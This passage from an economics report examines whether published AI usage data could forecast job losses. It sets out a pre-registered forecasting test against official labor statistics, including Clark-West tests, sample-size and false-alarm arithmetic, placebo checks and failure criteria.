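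Mandatory reporting would make it much harder for a company to stop sharing data when the results became inconvenient. It could also require every company to count the same unit, run old and new classifiers side by side, and report product changes. Those rules would address many of the artifacts that make today's figures hard to compare. But they would not make the figures representative of workers who don't use AI, and a badly chosen unit would be just as misleading if every company had to use it.

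The government can protect confidential data without relying only on summaries that companies prepare. BLS already collects payroll records from individual employers and publishes only totals. Chats are far more sensitive than payroll records, but BLS could audit how companies classify them without reading them. For example, it could write 10,000 artificial conversations, label each one and have every company run them through its classifier. BLS could then compare the companies' error rates and repeat the test whenever a company changed its model. The less the artificial conversations resembled real ones, the less reliable the test would be.

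Employer-level counts would be more valuable still. If AI companies reported monthly use by each business customer, BLS could match those figures to the same employers' tax records and check whether hiring fell after use rose. The Workforce Transparency Act would not allow this, because it would bar data that identifies an employer. Even then, BLS would miss employees who use personal accounts at work, unless it also surveyed them.

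## What a valid test against official series would require

Researchers could test usage data without waiting for employer-level records. They could use the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish to forecast an official job statistic before it comes out. Nobody has done this yet. The rules would have to be strict enough that luck couldn't easily produce a good result, and the test would have to run long enough to collect a useful number of forecasts.

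### Setting up the test

Before starting, researchers would need to specify one outcome, one population and one lead time. For example, they could forecast employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI, relative to other industries, four months before the Census Bureau publishes the figures. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured roughly this outcome with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which cover age and industry but not occupation. They gave each industry the average exposure of its occupations, and used 2022 employment to fix which fifth of industries counted as most exposed.

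The outcome a test measures has to match the kind of displacement the researchers expect. Chen (March 2026) notes in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that layoffs appear in unemployment claims, pressure on pay in wage data, and hiring freezes in job postings. A hiring freeze would probably come first, but it is the hardest to notice because employers never create the jobs. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory prioritized unemployment instead because they considered it the most direct measure of harm. A fall in postings for one job may not hurt anyone if openings in a related job increase.

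Either choice is defensible, but trying many outcomes and reporting only the best one is not. A useless signal with a 5 percent chance of passing a test on one outcome has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

Next, the researchers freeze the usage measure. They write down which products it covers, which classifier labels the conversations, how much use a task needs before it counts, and how they will turn the result into a signal, such as the three-month change in automated use. A frozen measure will gradually become outdated as people find new uses for AI. The researchers can introduce a better version at any time, but they have to start a new track record for it.

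Each forecast may use only data that were public on its date. A forecast made from Anthropic's dashboard on 16 November 2026 could have used data only up to early June. Any official figures in the model must also be the versions available on the forecast date, without later revisions. A language model that helps make the forecasts may have learned the outcome from its training data. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on job postings and kept past and future data strictly separate for this reason. The surest protection is to publish each forecast before the official figure, as Williams did with unemployment claims in March 2020.

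The usage data then have to improve on a baseline that includes past values of the outcome, unemployment claims, payroll records and job postings. The baseline should also include a fixed exposure score, such as the β ratings of what AI could do, which anyone can use for free to guess that programmers are at greater risk than cooks. Usage data are worth collecting for this purpose only if changes in use improve that guess.

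In a valid test, researchers score every forecast out of sample, first against the official figure as initially published and later against fuller counts. The later comparison can change the result. According to the latest benchmark estimate, the monthly employer survey undercounted information-sector jobs by 87,000, so a signal that predicted weak employment there could have matched the monthly figures but not the fuller count from tax records. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) allows this check after about five months, but only by industry. The annual occupational survey allows it by occupation, but needs about three years of panels to fully reflect a sudden fall in employment.

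### Comparing two sets of forecasts

Forecasters often compare two models with the Diebold-Mariano test, which two economists of those names proposed in 1995. For each month t, it subtracts the squared error of the model with usage data from the squared error of the baseline:

d(t) = e1(t)² − e2(t)²

A positive d means that the usage model came closer that month. The test divides the average of d by its standard error:

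DM = average of d / (s / √P)

Here, s is the standard deviation of d and P is the number of forecasts. If the models were equally accurate, DM would exceed 1.645 by chance about 5 percent of the time. Suppose the average of d is 0.006 and s is 0.03. After 36 months, DM is 0.006 / 0.005, or 1.2, which could easily be luck. After 100 months of the same performance, DM is 2.0.

The simple formula for the standard error works only for forecasts one period ahead. If a researcher forecasts April's figure in January and May's in February, a shock in March will affect both, so their errors aren't independent. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that in short series the usual correction can frequently produce a negative variance estimate, which is impossible for a real variance and leaves the test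 without a usable result. Tests of forecasts made several months ahead from two or three years of usage data would run this risk.

The comparison is also difficult because the models are what economists call *nested*. The usage model is the baseline plus a term for usage, so the two are identical if that term's coefficient is zero. Even if usage data has no predictive value, the estimated coefficient will rarely be exactly zero, so the usage model will add a little random noise to every forecast. Its errors should then be slightly larger than the baseline's. A tie is therefore weak evidence in favor of usage data, but it counts as no evidence under the ordinary test.

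Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. With y as the official figure, p1 as the baseline's forecast and p2 as the usage model's, they calculate

f(t) = (y − p1)² − [(y − p2)² − (p1 − p2)²]

The last term removes the error that the extra coefficient would be expected to cause. Suppose that in each of two months the baseline forecasts 4.0 percent unemployment and the usage model forecasts 4.2 percent.

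| Official figure | Baseline's squared error | Usage model's squared error | Unadjusted difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Average | 0.045 | 0.025 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

The researcher divides the average of f by its standard error and compares the result with 1.282 for a test at the 10 percent level or 1.645 at the 5 percent level. Only large positive values count as evidence, because the question is whether usage data help.

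The correction makes a large practical difference. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variable was useless, so a test at the 10 percent level should have found an improvement 10 percent of the time. In the median set, the adjusted test found one in about 8 percent of cases, and the unadjusted test in less than 1 percent. The unadjusted test would therefore also miss many real improvements.

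The usage model should pass the Clark-West test and also have a lower unadjusted error than the baseline. A positive Clark-West result shows that usage data contain some information about jobs, but the test removes part of the usage model's error, so the result can be positive even when the model's published forecasts were worse than the baseline's. The unadjusted error matters because it is the error in the forecasts an official would have used.

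### The classic criteria for leading indicators

Economists were choosing leading indicators long before they had digital traces. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, scored series such as new orders and stock prices from 0 to 100 on each of six criteria. They measured leads and lags against the National Bureau of Economic Research's dates for business cycle peaks and troughs. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) gives the weights for the criteria. The last column applies the criteria to AI usage data.

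| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score | AI usage data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | An important, well-understood role in the business cycle | A plausible link to jobs, but use can grow without job losses |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Good coverage, known errors, a long comparable history | Unrepresentative users and frequent breaks |
| Timing | 20% | Consistent leads at past turning points | No turning points to measure |
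| Conformity | 20% | A rise in every expansion, a fall in every contraction, no extra cycles | No full cycle to measure |
| Smoothness | 10% | Real turns that stand out quickly from noise | Weekends, holidays and product launches cause swings |
| Currency | 10% | Frequent and prompt publication | Public figures three weeks to more than five months old |

Two of the criteria, worth 40 percent of the score, can't yet be applied. On currency, meaning how promptly data become available, Moore and Shiskin wrote that a series arriving five or six months late is "apt to be of little use" for judging whether a downturn is under way. Anthropic's public figures were that old by November.

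Moore and Shiskin classed a series as leading only if its median lead was at least two months and it led at enough turning points that chance was an unlikely explanation. A useless series that was equally likely to turn before or after the economy would lead at two turning points out of two 25 percent of the time, but at five out of five only about 3 percent of the time.

In one of their examples, the unemployment rate for married men had led business cycle peaks by an average of 15 months, but the series began in 1954 and covered only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The total unemployment rate, which went back much further, suggested a typical lead of about 4 months. Someone who relied on the shorter series would have expected almost a year more warning than they were likely to get.

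Moore and Shiskin also lowered a series' score for extra cycles, such as the declines in many series during 1951 that no recession followed. If coding chats fell because programmers had moved to another product, and an analyst read the fall as a sign of job losses, it would count as an extra cycle.

### Small samples and single occupations

Usage data would be most valuable for single occupations, where official figures are slowest, but a monthly test at that level has very little to check forecasts against. At an unemployment rate of 3 percent, the simple sampling error is

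√(0.03 × 0.97 / n)

where n is the number of respondents. For a broad group with 15,000 respondents, the error is about 0.14 percentage points. For an occupation with 200, it is about 1.2 points. The true errors are larger, because people in the same household or neighborhood tend to resemble each other and the survey gives some answers more weight than others.

In the occupation with 200 respondents, 3 percent unemployment means six people. If the rate doubled to 6 percent, about six more respondents would be unemployed. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples of this size is about 2.1 points, so a 3-point rise would be only about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Sampling error could therefore make a perfect forecast of the doubling look wrong or a useless one look right.

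Pooling 12 months of answers would cut the error from 1.2 to about 0.35 points if the survey interviewed new people every month. But it interviews the same households several times, so the error would fall by less, and most of the pooled data would come from earlier months. The test therefore has to use broad groups of occupations, even though the earliest job losses may be confined to a few occupations.

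### How much displacement the null results rule out

A *null result* is a finding of no statistically significant effect. It is reassuring only if the study could have detected an effect worth worrying about.

Massenkoff and McCrory give a ballpark estimate that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in unemployment among highly exposed workers relative to unexposed ones. They could therefore detect what they call a Great Recession for white-collar workers, in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. In a more extreme case, if the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment would rise to 43 percent in the exposed group and from 4 to 13 percent nationally.

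A 1-point threshold is less sensitive than it seems because people leave unemployment over time. Suppose AI displaces workers at a constant rate, all of them become unemployed, and 45 percent of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. To keep unemployment 1 point higher, AI would have to displace about 0.45 percent of the group every month, or 17.5 percent over 39 months. Slower displacement could affect many people without reaching the threshold.

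That monthly rate of 45 percent comes from a November 2026 paper on null results by Chen and Meng, which replaced *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. They re-estimated two comparisons of employment in the household survey. One follows a tracker by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, and the other follows a design by Bharat Chandar, who also worked on the ADP payroll study. They found no relative loss of jobs in exposed occupations in either comparison.

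Chen and Meng then asked how large a loss the data could be hiding. Survey answers suggest that an hour of work with AI saves roughly 0.35 hours. *Full conversion* would mean that employers turned the whole saving into lower employment, so that every hour worked with AI removed 0.35 hours of paid work. Chen and Meng's model for an occupation is

change in log employment = −q × D × u

where u is the occupation's observed exposure, D converts exposure into the share of hours worked with AI, and q is the amount of employment lost per hour of AI use. In Chandar's design, D is 0.36, and exposure averages 0.31 more in the most exposed quarter of jobs than in the least exposed. Full conversion would therefore have reduced relative employment by about 0.35 × 0.36 × 0.31, or 3.9 percent.

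| | Budget Lab design | Chandar design |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Relative change in exposed employment | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95 percent interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest q that the data allow | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| q under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both designs, the largest employment loss consistent with the data is greater than the loss under full conversion, in which employers turn every hour that AI saves into lower employment. These comparisons might therefore have found nothing even if full conversion had occurred. The best estimates are slightly positive, so they aren't evidence that it did, but the null results don't distinguish full conversion from no displacement at all.

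Chance alone can produce an estimate as large as the effect of full conversion. Chen and Meng applied Chandar's design to 2015–2017, before ChatGPT was released, and found a relative change in employment of −3.9 percent, though the interval included zero.

The bounds depend on the strong assumptions that q is the same for every occupation and that hours of AI use rise in proportion to exposure. Chen and Meng couldn't confirm the second assumption within their groups. They also chose their method after seeing the main results. One version of the Budget Lab calculation seemed to rule out full conversion when they based its interval on 499 simulated samples, but no longer did when they used almost two million. Better measurements of AI hours by occupation would improve these bounds, and Chen and Meng recommend that employment trackers start reporting them.

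### False alarms

A signal can detect most job losses and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that a sustained fall in employment begins in 6 months out of 120. The signal catches 80 percent of these onsets and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 114 months:

- True alarms: 0.80 × 6 = 4.8
- False alarms: 0.10 × 114 = 11.4
- Share of alarms that are right: 4.8 / 16.2, or about 30 percent

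Onsets are rare, so even a modest false alarm rate in ordinary months produces more false alarms than correct ones. Reducing that rate from 10 to 2 percent would leave about 2.3 false alarms and make 68 percent of alarms correct. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 100 percent while keeping the false alarm rate at 10 percent would make only 34 percent of alarms correct.

Waiting for two alarming months in a row can reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent from month to month, this would cut their rate from 10 to 1 percent. In usage data they often wouldn't be, because a new product or classifier can shift the figures for many months. Waiting also shortens the lead by a month. Zarnowitz describes the same trade-off for older indicators, where smoothing a series makes it more reliable but delays its signal. Leading series averaged 57 for smoothness, compared with 87 for series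 that move with the economy.

Monitoring more occupations produces more false alarms. With 800 occupations, even a 1 percent monthly false alarm rate for each would produce about eight false alarms a month.

Zarnowitz's main remedy is to combine several indicators whose errors have different causes. A fall in junior job postings and a rise in automated use for the same occupation would be more convincing together than either alone, since a product launch at Anthropic could change the usage figures without affecting postings. The researchers would also need to choose the combination in advance and report how often it gave false alarms.

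### Too little history

OpenAI Signals has the longest regular public series, with 27 monthly observations from July 2024 to September 2026. A model that needs ten months of data before its first forecast could make 17 forecasts. OpenAI published the first 18 months all at once in February 2026, so most of those forecasts would have to be made retrospectively, using data that nobody outside the company had at the time.

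The number of forecasts a test needs depends on how large the improvement is compared with its month-to-month variation. To have an 80 percent chance of passing at the 5 percent level, the test needs about

(2.49 / k)²

independent forecasts, where k is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation. In the Diebold-Mariano example, k was 0.006 / 0.03, or 0.2, which would require about 155 months, or almost 13 years. If k were 0.5, 25 months would be enough. A test that began in January 2027 could therefore give a clear answer by early 2029 if usage data were very informative, but not if they helped only a little.

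A valid test needs a turning point in employment as well as enough months of data. Economists haven't agreed that AI caused any downturn so far, so nobody can check whether usage rose before one. Cao and colleagues had to start their analysis of online discussion in June 2022 to avoid a break in job postings around that date. This made their statistics more reliable but removed the clearest turning point in their data.

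A *panel* that follows many occupations, regions or firms at once provides more comparisons. But if all of them respond to the same shocks, they aren't independent. With N groups whose results have an average correlation of r with each other, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between occupations, r, is 0.3, then 22 occupation groups provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, and 800 single occupations provide about as much as 3.3. Researchers can remove the shared movement by comparing groups within each month. They would then learn whether employment falls first where AI use rises fastest, but not when a general decline will begin.

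Panels of firms are the most informative because firms adopt AI at different times. But Meng and Chen cite such studies with conflicting results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career jobs in Denmark linked to adoption. Another study associated the adoption of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. A coefficient estimated at one set of firms might therefore have the wrong sign for another.

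### Predicting job losses and attributing them to AI

A forecast can correctly predict job losses without being right about their cause. Such a forecast is enough for an unemployment office preparing for more claims, but a government deciding whether to tax or restrict AI would need evidence that AI caused the losses.

The cause of job losses also affects how long a forecast will keep working. Suppose higher interest rates reduce junior hiring while AI use grows for unrelated reasons. A model fitted to data from this period would link more AI use to fewer junior jobs. If rates then fell and hiring recovered, AI use would probably keep growing, and the model would predict losses that didn't happen.

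Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate in the states of the bank's district to what it calls AI job demand.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *The Trouble with Timing* that the decline began too early for AI to be its main driver. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They blame higher interest rates instead, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

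A *placebo test* repeats the analysis where AI can't be the cause. If the same result appears, the original result is weak evidence about AI. Meng and Chen did this for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermath, using data from 21 states. They compared employment of 22- to 24-year-olds with that of 35- to 44-year-olds, in exposed industries and in others. By this measure, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell about 16 percent between 2021–22 and the end of 2025. It fell about 15 percent in the 2001 period and 18 percent in the 2008–2009 period.

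So a pattern of this size can occur without AI. But exposed industries also lost older workers in the earlier recessions, while recently the number of older workers in those industries seems to have held steady. The recent decline is also larger than Meng and Chen usually found in periods without a downturn, so an unusual cause is still possible.

A test of usage data could include these placebos:

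| Other explanation | Placebo test | Result that would weaken the case for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Replace AI use with each industry's past sensitivity to rates | Forecasts improve just as much |
| Remote work | Look at jobs that people can do from home but rarely use AI for | Junior employment falls just as much |
| Technology hiring cycle | Leave out technology firms and computer occupations | The improvement disappears |
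| Ordinary recessions | Repeat the comparison for 2001 and 2008–2009 | The decline is about as large |
| Shared trends | Replace AI use with an unrelated series that rose steadily | Forecasts improve just as much |

Passing all five wouldn't prove that AI caused the losses, because something else could affect the same jobs at the same time. The interest-rate test also depends on a good measure of sensitivity, and Meng and Chen found that theirs couldn't rule out interest rates as a cause.

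### What would count as failure

The researchers should publish the conditions for failure together with the protocol. For a monthly forecast, a reasonable set would be that the usage measure fails if any of these is true at the end of the test:

- Its Clark-West statistic is below 1.645.
- It lowers the typical forecast error by less than 5 percent, about what ADP's payroll records added to a strong baseline.
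- The improvement disappears when the researchers leave out any single quarter or the months around a major product change.
- More than half of its alarms are false.
- The improvement disappears when they score the forecasts against the fuller counts.

The 5 percent figure and the limit on false alarms are judgments, and an agency that only wants a reason to look more closely could accept more false alarms. A valid test requires that nobody change these limits after seeing the results.

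A measure that predicts job losses no better than a steadily rising series fails a placebo test and shouldn't be presented as a measure of AI's effect, even if its forecasts have been accurate so far.

The researchers also need a rule for an unclear result. With 17 forecasts and a small true improvement, the measure would probably fail the first condition even if it worked. If the interval around the estimated improvement includes both zero and 5 percent, the test hasn't shown that usage data are useless, and it should continue under the same rules. The protocol should also set a final date so that an unsuccessful test doesn't run forever. The calculation for k = 0.5 suggests at least 25 months of forecasts, and the test should run longer if no sustained fall in employment has begun by then.
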